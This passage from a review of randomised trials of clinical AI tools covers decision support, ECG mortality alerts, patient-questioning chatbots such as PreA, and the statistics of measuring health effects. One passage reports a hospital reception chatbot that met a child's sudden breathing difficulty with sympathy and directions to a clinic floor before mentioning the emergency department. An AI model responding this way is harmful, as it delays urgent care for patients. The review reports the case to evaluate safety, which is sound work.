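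Showing that the AI was no worse was still useful, because an interim analysis had found that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with it. AI Consult gives clinicians extra messages to read, so the case for it depends more on improving care. In the earlier Nairobi study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

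#### More cancers found at screening

The Swedish trial showed that the AI improved sensitivity. At screening, radiologists found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it, which were 80.5% and 73.8% of the cancers diagnosed in each group. Specificity was the same in both groups.

They therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, there would have been only about 33 fewer. Most of the additional cancers would thus probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped some of the women, but others may have had cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and treatment could only harm those women. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many women fall into each group. The trial has so far shown better detection with less work, but it has not shown that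 women live longer as a result.

#### A trial that counted deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) measured survival among 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. The study's software uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. If the risk was high, the patient's physician received a warning. The warning included the instruction "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions," according to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*.

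Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the usual-care group. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. These patients also received more intensive care in the alert group. This pattern makes it more believable that the alerts reduced deaths, because a benefit among patients who triggered no warning would have been hard to explain.

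The trial met its main goal of reducing deaths. Topol notes in *When Medical AI is Lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had mortality as its main measure. But the upper end of the confidence interval is only just below 1, and only 39 physicians took part. In a secondary result, 0.2% of high-risk patients died of heart problems with the alerts and 2.4% without them. This fall of more than 90% looks too large to take at face value.

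Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths, but a hospital can have good evidence that a tool saves lives before anyone knows which decisions were responsible. Several of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. A similar result from independent researchers would make the finding much more secure.

### Typical effects on care and on health

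The Taiwanese result is unusual among trials of decision support. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. Its search ended in 2019, so the trials predate tools such as AI Consult. The software increased the share of patients who received recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. Without it, about 39% typically received that care.

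Thirty trials also reported how many patients reached a clinical goal, such as a target blood pressure, or had an event such as a readmission or death. The median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. Some of these measures are still surrogates for health, since a patient can reach a blood pressure target without feeling any different.

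Even when the software works, one would expect it to affect health less than it affects decisions. Suppose six more patients in every 100 receive a drug because of the software, and the drug prevents a heart attack in one of every 50 people who take it. The software would then prevent about one heart attack per 800 patients.

A newer review of 74 randomised trials of digital safety tools in primary care found the same pattern. ReachMD's *Digital Primary Care Tools Improve Patient Safety Measures* (2026) reports odds ratios of 1.46 for process measures related to medicines, 1.77 for other process measures, such as timely tests, and 1.17 (1.06 to 1.30) for adverse events, including hospital admissions. Ratios above 1 here mean improvement, so the tools seem to reduce harm. However, the results varied widely, and small trials seemed to report larger effects.

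Reviews of AI tools provide no stronger evidence of better health. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 randomised trials and found a significant benefit on the main measure in 22, but this was usually a process measure. In pooled trials of decision support that analyses images, the risk of major cardiovascular events was 26% lower, though the reviewers had low or very low certainty in all their pooled results. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found limited and inconsistent effects on clinicians, patients and health systems.

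### Choosing a health measure

Researchers measuring health must choose between outcomes with different weaknesses. The table shows how often several outcomes occurred among patients treated or screened without the AI.

| Outcome | Frequency without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital admission within 14 days, Kenyan trial | 0.4% | Too rare to reveal a modest effect |
| Treatment failure within 14 days, Kenyan trial | 2.0% | Counts a death and a return visit for a lingering cough equally |
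| Not feeling better after eight days, Korom and colleagues | 4.3% | Covers only patients who answer the telephone |
| Unplanned return to Penda, Korom and colleagues | 6.2% | Patients may return because a clinician sensibly told them to |
| Interval cancer, Gommers and colleagues | 0.18% | Does not show whether women live longer |
| Death within 90 days, Lin and colleagues | 4.3% | Includes many deaths that no alert could prevent |

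Judging care by return visits can even make bad care look good. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they thought they needed. The comparison was unplanned and not randomised, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

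The same problem could affect the Kenyan trial's main measure. If AI Consult leads an officer not to prescribe a useless antibiotic for a viral cough, and the patient comes back a week later still coughing, the trial may count a good decision as a treatment failure. If the officer had prescribed the antibiotic, the patient might have waited for the cough to pass.

Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed main outcome for a tool that advises on every kind of complaint. A measure for one disease would miss most of what the tool does, while a general measure would include many more patients the tool could not help than patients it could. A sensible compromise would be to use a general measure for all patients and a longer follow-up for a few conditions with effective treatments. Finding high blood pressure cannot prevent many strokes in 14 days, but researchers could check six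 months later whether the patient's blood pressure was under control.

### What makes a health effect visible

The Taiwanese trial had several advantages over the Kenyan one. Its patients were seriously ill, so deaths were common enough to compare. The software identified roughly the 10% at highest risk, and the hospitals could give them more intensive care straight away. In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult mostly advised on patients who would soon recover, and the officers had fewer ways to help those who would not.

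Focusing on a few related conditions does not guarantee an effect, even in a large trial. Ong and colleagues include a British trial of AI stethoscopes that covered more than 1.5 million patients. Practices that received the stethoscopes and training did not record more new diagnoses of heart failure than other practices (ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02). If a tool does not help clinicians find more patients with a disease, it is unlikely to improve health through earlier treatment.

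An effect is also easier to see where existing care leaves more room for improvement. Kwan and colleagues found larger gains in trials where fewer patients had been receiving the recommended care. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so AI Consult may have had less to correct there than elsewhere. Gains in recommended care were also 4.8 percentage points larger when the software required clinicians to give a reason for rejecting its advice, and 4.4 points larger when it let them carry out the recommended action within it.

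Researchers testing a general tool could focus on high-risk patients, as the Taiwanese trial did. If AI Consult ran silently in the comparison group, as it did in the earlier Nairobi study, it could identify patients with red alerts in both groups. In that study, diagnostic errors fell by 32% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, twice the reduction across all visits. The researchers would have to select patients by the first alert in a visit, before any advice had changed the notes. They would also need officers who had not used the tool before, because those who have learned from it trigger fewer alerts.

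## Patient experience as a measure of benefit

An assistant that asks patients questions can improve a visit even for those who would have recovered anyway. Patient experience is also much easier to study than health, because researchers can ask about the visit the same day and almost every patient has something to report, whereas few primary care patients have a bad health outcome. But trials have had mixed results on whether chatbots improve patient experience, and a patient may enjoy a conversation in which the software misses a dangerous symptom.

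### Experience, satisfaction and patient-reported health

Patients use experience questionnaires to report what happened during their care. The Chinese Outpatient Experience Questionnaire, for example, covers how carefully the doctor listened and whether the doctor explained the effects of medicines in a way the patient could understand. *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* presents another, which focuses on whether care is well coordinated and suits the person receiving it.

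Satisfaction is the patient's overall judgment of their care. The Chinese questionnaire has a short section on it, including whether the patient would choose the same hospital again. In HCAHPS, a survey of people who have stayed in US hospitals, patients rate the hospital from 0 to 10. These judgments depend on patients' expectations as well as the care they received. A patient who expected two minutes with the doctor may be delighted with five, and someone who wanted an antibiotic may be unhappy even if the doctor gave excellent advice.

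Patient-reported health is how patients say they feel and function. The EQ-5D questionnaire asks whether they have trouble walking, and the PHQ-9 asks how often they have felt down in the past two weeks. The Nairobi clinics were measuring health, not experience, when they phoned patients to ask whether they felt better.

Researchers often mix measures of patient experience and health outcomes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Conversational Agents to Improve Patient Experience* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines patient experience as general satisfaction, but its total score also covers whether the visit relieved or prevented health problems. Among 394 people surveyed in China who had recently visited a hospital, those who had used a chatbot as part of the visit gave an average score of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for the others.

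Nobody had assigned these people to use a chatbot, and those who used one reported better health. They also rated their doctors higher on protecting their privacy, which a chatbot that takes a history is unlikely to affect. At least part of the gap is therefore probably due to differences in who used the chatbots.

### The PreA trial

The PreA trial avoids that problem because researchers randomly assigned people to use the chatbot or not. They approached people in the waiting rooms of two hospitals between February and April 2025. The analysis covered 2,069 people, about a fifth of them relatives or other carers, who saw 111 specialists in 24 medical disciplines. Each of the three groups (PreA alone, PreA with help from staff, and no PreA) had about 690 people.

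The chat took about three and a half minutes. The specialist then read PreA's report on the patient's phone, which Tao and colleagues chose to prevent doctors from copying the report straight into their notes. For patients who had not used PreA, the specialist received a report that gave only age and sex.

The table compares patients who used PreA alone with those who did not use it. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and every difference was statistically significant. The trial's three main measures were consultation length, ease of communication and care coordination.

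| Measure | Without PreA | With PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Doctor's regard for the patient, rated by patients | 3.43 | 4.02 |
| Satisfaction, rated by patients | 3.41 | 3.99 |
| Acceptability for future use, rated by patients | 2.81 | 3.79 |
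| Care coordination, rated by doctors | 1.73 | 3.69 |

Help from staff made no detectable difference, so patients who could use a phone seemed able to use PreA by themselves. At the end of their shifts, 65% of the specialists said PreA was useful for their decisions and 54% said it reduced their workload.

Specialists in the trial also saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it, and waiting times were about the same for both groups' patients. This comparison is weaker because doctors were not randomly assigned to take part, and those who joined may already have worked faster.

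The benefit to patients was less clear in some groups. People with high incomes and those visiting children's departments did not rate the doctor as significantly more attentive with PreA. However, the two trial groups in the table included only 86 people from children's departments, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit there.

### Basu's criticisms and the researchers' answers

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) calls the trial one of the more rigorous of its kind but argues that it leaves the most important questions unanswered.

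#### Ratings from people who knew

Two of the three main results are ratings by people who knew whether the patient had used PreA. Patients may have given higher ratings because the chatbot was new or because they got extra attention. Specialists did not know whether a patient had received help from staff, but they could easily tell a full report from one that gave only age and sex.

The bare report also helps explain the large rise in care coordination. Specialists rated how much the report helped them provide care, and almost any medical history would be more helpful than age and sex alone. Basu accepts that the comparison is defensible, because patients in this system often go straight to a specialist without a referral letter. But the comparison cannot show whether PreA's report is better than a paper form that patients fill in while they wait.

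In their paper, Tao and colleagues gave three answers to the concern about blinding. The ratings agreed with an objective measure, the length of the consultation. The specialists' notes did not differ between groups. Consultations without PreA were about as long as usual, which makes it less likely that doctors changed how they treated those patients.

These answers help only a little. The timing is the most reliable of the three main results because it came from hospital and software records, but the doctors being timed could still tell who had used PreA. Similar notes are weak evidence of whether novelty raised patients' ratings. Basu finds the answers reasonable but still thinks novelty and attention could explain some of the improvement.

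#### Time moved from doctors to patients

Consultations became shorter partly because patients did some of the work beforehand. Patients who used PreA alone spent about 6.7 minutes on the chat and consultation combined, compared with 4.4 minutes in the consultation for those who did not. Patients typically waited about half an hour anyway, so the chat may have been little inconvenience. Doctors needed about 11 seconds longer to read PreA's report than the bare one, which reduces the time they saved per patient from about 1.3 minutes to 1.1.

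Basu worries about who will do this extra work if such tools spread. Clinics with few doctors have the most reason to use the tools, so poorer patients could end up dealing mainly with software while richer patients still spend time with a doctor.

#### No measure of accuracy or safety

The trial did not check diagnoses against a reference standard or count repeat visits, missed conditions or harm. Tao and colleagues compared a sample of PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 67% of cases and rarely conflicted. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had not recorded a diagnosis. But the specialists had read PreA's reports before writing their notes, so agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

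The researchers defend their choice of measures by saying that consultation length, coordination and ease of communication are established proxies for effective, patient-centred care. They also describe their evidence as preliminary and call for larger trials with longer follow-up. Consultation length is a poor proxy here, because a doctor who already has only four minutes could save a minute by skipping part of the examination. The trial gives fairly good evidence that PreA saved doctors' time and some evidence that patients preferred the visit, but it cannot show whether their care was safer or more accurate.

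### Other trials of chatbots

A study can control for the novelty of a chatbot by giving one to every participant. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did this with 802 users of Google's health app in the United States. Some talked to an assistant that guided them through preparing for an appointment, including what to expect and what to ask. The others talked to the same language model given only minimal instructions.

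Of those who answered a survey straight after the chat, 74% felt prepared with the guided version and 57% with the basic one. Novelty cannot easily explain that difference. But the survey measured how people felt before the appointment, and only 59 people later reported on a visit. Of these, about 72% of the guided group and 69% of the basic group said they had raised the topics they had prepared, so it is unclear whether the guidance changed the visits.

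An earlier trial in China tested a chatbot at hospital reception desks, where patients ask for directions, simple medical advice and help choosing a department. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan et al., 2024) compared about 1,080 conversations handled by nurses with the chatbot and a similar number handled by nurses alone. Patients had to repeat a question in 3% of conversations with the chatbot and 14% without it, and negative emotion appeared in 2% and 8%, respectively. Empathy scores were 4.14 out of 5 with the chatbot and 3.27 without it, and satisfaction scores were 3.91 and 3.39. Scores for factual accuracy and safety barely differed.

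#### A chatbot that may have made visits feel worse

A much larger trial points the other way. Its preregistration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), listed patients' and doctors' perceptions of the visit among the main outcomes. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in July 2026.

The trial ran for a month in 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan. Researchers randomly selected half of 11,666 visits and offered patients a chatbot before them. Patients used it before 17% of the selected visits. The chatbot discussed their symptoms and gave them general medical information, but unlike PreA, it did not send the doctor a report.

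Among patients who answered a survey, 83.3% of those offered the chatbot were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. Patients offered the chatbot were about two percentage points less likely to say that communication had been very smooth, and fewer of them intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90%). Both of these differences were statistically significant.

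Doctors had a different impression. Of those whose patients had access to the chatbot, 37% described communication as very smooth, compared with 31% of other doctors. They were also more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly. These differences are uncertain because only 171 doctors answered.

The patient survey has weaknesses too. Patients answered it after only 11% of visits where the chatbot was offered and 13.5% of visits where it was not. If 17% of respondents had used the chatbot and it affected only them, the intention to follow advice would have had to fall by about 32 percentage points among users to produce the overall drop. That is hard to believe, so either users answered the survey much more often than others, or respondents who were offered the chatbot differed in some other way from those who were not. Hospital records showed no difference in whether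 patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

Still, given this result, developers should not assume that a popular chatbot improves the visit. Of the users who rated this chatbot, 84% found it very helpful. Chen and colleagues suggest that such patients may arrive expecting more explanation than they get in a visit of about nine minutes. In the PreA trial, however, specialists received the same information as the patient, which may partly explain why patients there reported smoother visits.

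### A benefit in itself or a sign of better care

On one view, patient experience is a benefit in itself, so a tool that improves it does some good even if no one recovers sooner. Suppose two patients have the same infection, take the same tablets and recover on the same day. The first patient's doctor listens and explains the treatment, while the second's hardly looks up from the screen. Most people would say the first patient received better care.

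Supporters of the information standard have reason to accept part of the case for measuring patient experience when the tool is an assistant that questions patients. PreA produces a conversation as well as a report, so even on the argument from control, it is fair to ask whether patients can understand that conversation and feel respected in it.

The case for counting patient experience as a benefit is stronger than the case for counting satisfaction. An explanation that the patient understood is worth having, but a patient can be satisfied with poor treatment. An improvement in experience also has to be weighed against a tool's other effects. A gain of half a point on a five-point experience scale may justify buying a cheap chatbot, but few people would accept more missed heart attacks in exchange for it.

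A good patient experience could also be a sign of better care. A patient who feels at ease may mention an embarrassing symptom, and one who understands the instructions is more likely to take the tablets correctly. Anyone who uses experience as a surrogate for health needs evidence that improving experience improves health.

### How experience relates to safety and health

Many studies have found an association between good patient experience and good care. *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* cites research that linked experience to safety and clinical effectiveness across many diseases and settings. *Elements of patient satisfaction* describes a study by Boulding and colleagues in which patients who were more satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning had a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction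 in perioperative settings* reports that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient in the 30 days after major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. Much of the saving came from lower spending on care after discharge and from fewer readmissions.

These links do not show that making care more pleasant makes it safer. Good staffing could improve both, by giving staff time to listen to patients and catch mistakes. If a badly staffed hospital adds a friendly chatbot, its experience scores could rise without its care becoming any safer.

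Health may also affect satisfaction. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used a national survey of 10,157 US adults and found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied with their care. Satisfied patients could therefore be healthier on average even if satisfaction does not improve their health.

According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a prominent study by Fenton and colleagues found that the most satisfied patients made fewer emergency visits but had more hospital admissions, higher spending and higher mortality. Good health making people more satisfied cannot explain the higher mortality, because that would lower mortality among the most satisfied. Doctors may sometimes please patients by agreeing to unnecessary and risky treatment. Alternatively, seriously ill people may get to know their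 doctors well and value them more. The study was not a trial, so it cannot show that satisfaction causes harm, but it is a good reason not to treat a high satisfaction score as proof of good care.

#### Patients and clinicians judging the same conversation

Tan and colleagues tested the connection between patient satisfaction and clinical quality more directly. Three primary care clinicians rated a sample of the chats for safety, appropriateness, completeness and fit with the patient's situation. None of the patients' survey answers correlated significantly with any of these ratings. The researchers concluded that patient satisfaction cannot replace a check of clinical quality.

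The conclusion is sensible, but the result is weaker than it sounds. The study tested whether correlations exceeded 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a weaker correlation could still exist. Clinicians also rated more than 90% of the chats as safe throughout, so there were few differences in safety for patients' ratings to reflect. The guided assistant improved both patients' ratings and clinicians' ratings for completeness. A change in design can therefore improve both, even if the chats patients rated highest were not the ones clinicians rated highest.

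The Sichuan trial is another reason for caution. Patients offered the chatbot seemed slightly less happy with the visit, yet they were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. The difference in return visits was only marginally significant and may reflect patients' habits rather than their health, but it does not support the idea that better experience goes with better health.

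### Effects that experience scores cannot register

A tool that patients don't see may improve their care without them noticing. The equal satisfaction scores in the Kenyan trial are therefore very weak evidence about whether AI Consult helped. If the software prompts an officer to change a dose, the patient has no way of knowing that the first choice was wrong. Satisfaction scores can still reveal side effects, such as an officer spending the visit looking at the screen.

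Scores already near the top leave little room for improvement. In Sichuan, about 86% of patients were very satisfied without the chatbot. If the chatbot had made a quarter of the rest very satisfied, the share would have risen by 3.5 percentage points, about the margin of error when comparing the 640 respondents offered the chatbot with the 789 other patients of the same doctors. The PreA trial started from an average satisfaction of 3.41 out of 5, so it had much more room to show a gain.

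Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about specific events. A patient who is very satisfied overall may still report that nobody explained the side effects of a new medicine, and a tool could change that answer.

### When a good score misleads

Patients can judge whether someone listened to them but usually cannot tell which question was left out. The woman with the sudden headache might have given the highest rating to software that never asked how it began. She would have had no reason to change her mind until the bleed became obvious, perhaps long after she had filled in the survey.

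Wan and colleagues give an example of a kind reply that was also dangerous. A parent said that a child who had been coughing was now wheezing and had suddenly started struggling to breathe. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department and offered to warn the staff there. The chatbot expressed sympathy, gave directions to the children's department on the third floor and only afterwards mentioned that they could also go to the emergency department. It ended by wishing them a smooth visit. The nurse's reply scored 5 out of 5 for safety, and the chatbot's 1.

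Averages can hide such cases. In the reception trial, the average safety score was 4.03 with the chatbot and 4.00 without it. Tan and colleagues looked for chats that clinicians rated as useful but not fully safe or appropriate, and found about five among 189 with the guided assistant and none among 83 with the basic chatbot. These numbers are too small to show that guidance adds risk, but a satisfaction survey would probably not identify those chats.

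A low satisfaction score can also mislead. The Sichuan chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics, but it recommended tests freely. Patients offered it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. Overprescribing is common in China, so some of those patients may have received better care and liked it less. Others may have gone without a medicine they needed. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know which effect was larger, and it cannot be determined from a satisfaction score.

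Evaluators of an AI assistant that questions patients should ask the patients about the visit and have clinicians check the same conversations for missed danger signs. They should report the two results separately, because in a combined score, high marks for courtesy could offset a missed emergency.

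## Why health gains are hard to credit to a questioning or triage assistant

A questioning or triage assistant is usually used before the clinician sees the patient, and many steps follow before the patient recovers. Each step shrinks the assistant's average effect on health and adds other possible explanations for any change. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off this creates for trial planners between measures that are easier to attribute to the model and measures, such as mortality, that matter more clinically but may have many other causes.

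### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a health service introduces a questioning assistant and has 10,000 visits:

1. In 1,000 visits (10%), usual care would miss a decisive fact, such as a medicine or danger sign that should change the plan.
2. The assistant elicits the fact in 500 of those visits (half).
3. Clinicians act on it in 300 of the 500 (60%).
4. Acting on it prevents a bad outcome for 30 of the 300 patients (10%).

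The assistant prevents 30 bad outcomes in 10,000 visits. This lowers the share of patients who have a bad outcome by 0.3 percentage points, for example from 2.0% to 1.7%.

That would probably justify paying for a cheap tool, but clinicians would hardly notice it. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have one such success about every 17 working days, without knowing which patient it was.

If the assistant drew out every missed fact and clinicians always acted on it, bad outcomes would fall from 2.0% to 1.0%. Agweyu and colleagues designed the Kenyan trial of AI Consult to detect the same reduction.

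#### How many patients a trial would need

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two percentages. Before any allowance for clustering, it is:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of patients with the event in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the tool made no difference, about one trial in 20 would still appear to show a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four trials in five would detect a real difference of the expected size. The first term comes to about 7.85.

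For bad outcomes, p₁ is 0.020 and p₂ is 0.017. The term in square brackets is 0.0363 and the squared difference is 0.000009, so the trial needs about 31,700 patients in each group. If errors in the assistant's summaries caused ten bad outcomes per 10,000 visits, the net benefit would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2 percentage points. Because the formula squares the difference, the trial would then need about 73,000 patients per group.

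Researchers could instead count the visits in which the clinician misses the decisive fact or does not act on it. In the example, the share of these visits falls from 10% to 7%, and a trial needs only about 1,350 patients per group to detect the difference. If researchers count only the visits in which the clinician misses the fact, the share falls from 10% to 5%, and about 430 patients per group are enough.

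#### Why patients of the same clinician add less information

These numbers assume that researchers randomise each patient separately. If they randomise clinicians, they have to multiply them by the design effect, which Rutterford and colleagues give as 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Here n is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. It is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than other patients, and 1 if each clinician's patients all have the same result.

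With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01, or 1.89.

| What researchers count | Without assistant | With assistant | Patients per group, randomised individually | Patients per group, randomised by clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive fact never comes to light | 10% | 5% | 430 | 820 |
| Clinician misses the fact or does not act on it | 10% | 7% | 1,350 | 2,600 |
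| Bad outcome | 2.0% | 1.7% | 31,700 | 60,000 |

A trial measuring bad outcomes would need about 665 clinicians in each group. The Kenyan trial had about 50, which would be more than enough to detect the change in missed facts.

Recruiting more patients per clinician helps little. At this correlation, 90 patients of one clinician provide as much information as about 48 unrelated patients, and 900 provide as much as about 90. Recruiting more clinicians is better, although usually more expensive. Rutterford and colleagues add that a trial needs even more patients if the number per clinician varies widely.

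The correlation is itself a guess, and a small error in it can greatly change the number of patients needed. *A community health worker-led multimedia intervention to increase cervical cancer screening uptake* cites a review of primary care research in which the median was 0.005 and the middle half of values ran from 0 to 0.021. At 0.021, the trial of bad outcomes would need about 91,000 patients per group. *Practical health co-operation*, the plan for a trial of referral forms in Norway, gives a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.08, which with 150 patients per clinic meant design effects from 1.15 to 12.9.

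The correlation could also be higher for missed facts than for bad outcomes, because clinicians probably differ more in how they take a history than in how their patients recover. If it were 0.05, the trial of missed facts would need about 7,400 patients per group, still far fewer than 60,000.

#### The Kenyan estimate

The hypothetical trial would need about 120,000 patients in total. The Kenyan team's estimate of more than 100,000 is similar, but it was for deaths and hospital admissions, which were rarer, affecting about 0.4% of patients without the AI. After the Kenyan trial's safety board first met, the sponsor hired two independent academics to work out how many patients a study of these outcomes would need. To detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, the formula gives about 110,000 patients in total, before any allowance for clustering.

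The Kenyan estimate reflects a rare outcome, while the hypothetical trial has a more common outcome and a smaller proportional effect. A trial of an assistant that modestly reduced deaths would have to detect a small proportional effect on a rare outcome.

### Other reasons an effect is hard to see

A very large trial can deal with chance, but other problems can hide an effect or create the appearance of one, and enrolling more patients would not fix them.

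#### The clinician would have asked anyway

The 10% in the example is the share of visits in which the clinician would still have missed the fact by the end. Evaluators can easily measure a much larger share instead. Suppose they compare the assistant's summary with the patient's booking form and find a new decisive fact in 30% of visits. If doctors would have uncovered five out of six of those facts themselves, the assistant adds a fact they would have missed in only 5% of visits.

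To measure that contribution, researchers need a group of visits in which the doctor works without the summary.

#### Most complaints get better by themselves

One patient in the AMIE clinic study missed the appointment because the symptoms had gone. Brodeur and colleagues later checked the record and found that missing it had done no harm. A clinic that surveyed its patients a week after they used an assistant would find many such recoveries, but nearly as many would have happened without the assistant.

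People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so on average they improve afterwards. Comparing the same patients before and after they use a tool will therefore usually make the tool look more effective than it is.

#### Colleagues share what they learn

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group benefit from the tool. In the Kenyan trial, officers with and without AI Consult worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Only the AI group's logins displayed the tool's advice, and each officer worked in a separate room, but Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out some sharing. The researchers excluded 306 patients whom officers from both groups had treated. An error in setting up the record system also briefly gave some comparison-group officers access to the tool, which led to 45 recorded violations of the trial's rules.

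Contamination makes the groups more alike. If a quarter of the benefit in the hypothetical example reached the comparison group, the difference would fall from 0.3 to 0.225 points. The trial would then need about 55,000 patients per group instead of 31,700, before adjusting for clustering. The extra patients would make the difference easier to detect, but the trial would still underestimate the benefit.

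Randomising whole clinics would prevent most sharing but make the clusters much larger. The Kenyan clinics averaged about 580 patients each, which gives a design effect of nearly 7 at a correlation of 0.01 and nearly 4 at 0.005. Some contamination may therefore be acceptable, especially with a questioning assistant. A colleague could apply shared advice on treating high blood pressure to many patients, but would learn little about the next patient from a summary of one patient's history.

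#### Staffing and working methods change at the same time

ESTEEM, a large English trial, tested telephone triage by general practitioners (GPs) or by nurses using decision-support software, for patients who wanted a same-day appointment. According to *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*, practices also trained staff, reorganised reception and changed how they managed appointments. *Implementing telephone triage in general practice* adds that practices had some freedom in how they organised triage.

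The trial could show what happened when practices adopted the whole package, but it could not separate the software's effect from that of the other changes. Comparing the nurses with the GPs would not isolate the software's effect either, because the two groups differed in training as well as in whether they had the software.

A clinic that only compares this year with last year will find it even harder to tell what caused an improvement. If it hired two nurses in the month it installed a triage assistant, either the nurses or the assistant could explain shorter waits.

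#### The model changes during the study

Brodeur and colleagues replaced AMIE's underlying model after 50 conversations because limited computing power was making replies slow. They expected the faster model to be only slightly worse, but the study was far too small to check. Reliably detecting even a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% would take about 60 patients per version, and detecting a fall to 80% would take about 200.

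Because recruitment was slow, the researchers also raised the payment for chatting with AMIE from $25 to $50 midway through the study. The higher payment may have attracted different patients, so a difference between the earlier and later patients would not necessarily have come from the model.

McKinney and colleagues suggest specifying a locked model version for an evaluation. This makes the result easier to interpret but ties it to that version. Agweyu and colleagues therefore present their result as a benchmark for its time, not as a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

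If a developer has to update a model during a trial, researchers can record which version each patient used. Better still, they can randomise which clinicians get the update first. That would show whether the new version is better, though detecting a modest improvement in health would again require tens of thousands of patients.

### Triage changes who reaches the clinic

A triage assistant affects who gets an appointment, when, and where. The patients who reach the clinic therefore differ from those who came before the assistant was introduced, and comparing the two groups can be badly misleading. A questioning assistant does not create this problem if every patient goes on to see the same clinician.

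Suppose 1,000 people contact a practice and 100 of them are seriously ill. If the practice sees everyone, 20 of those 100 have a bad outcome and nobody else does. The practice then introduces an assistant that advises 600 people to stay at home, including 10 who are seriously ill. Two of those 10 would have had a bad outcome anyway, but because of the delay, five do.

| People | Number | Seriously ill | Bad outcomes | Rate |
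|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistant: everyone, all seen | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2.0% |
| With assistant: seen at the practice | 400 | 90 | 18 | 4.5% |
| With assistant: advised to stay at home | 600 | 10 | 5 | 0.8% |
| With assistant: everyone who sought care | 1,000 | 100 | 23 | 2.3% |

Among patients seen at the practice, the rate of bad outcomes more than doubles, although the doctors treat them as well as before. All the extra harm occurs among those who stay at home, even though their rate looks low. Only the last row shows the true effect of three more bad outcomes per 1,000 people.

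The error can also go the other way. If the assistant instead sent 50 of the seriously ill patients straight to hospital, and they did no better there, the practice's own rate of bad outcomes would still fall from 2.0% to about 1.1%.

Adjusting for how ill patients are when they arrive does not reliably fix this, because the assistant's triage may have delayed some of them and so affected how ill they were on arrival.

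#### How to count everyone who sought care

Researchers can avoid the problem by defining the study population before triage takes place:

1. **Start with the request for help.** *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage*, the plan for ESTEEM, set out to recruit all patients seeking a non-emergency same-day appointment, apart from temporary residents and those aged 12 to 15. Patients entered the count whether or not they later saw a doctor.
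2. **Randomise practices or periods of time.** When an assistant moves one patient up the queue, another has to wait longer. If researchers randomised patients within a practice, the tool could seem to help one group simply by delaying the other. ESTEEM randomised whole practices.
3. **Follow everyone for the same length of time, wherever they go.** This includes people who stayed at home, went to another clinic or called an ambulance. ESTEEM followed patients for four weeks after the request.
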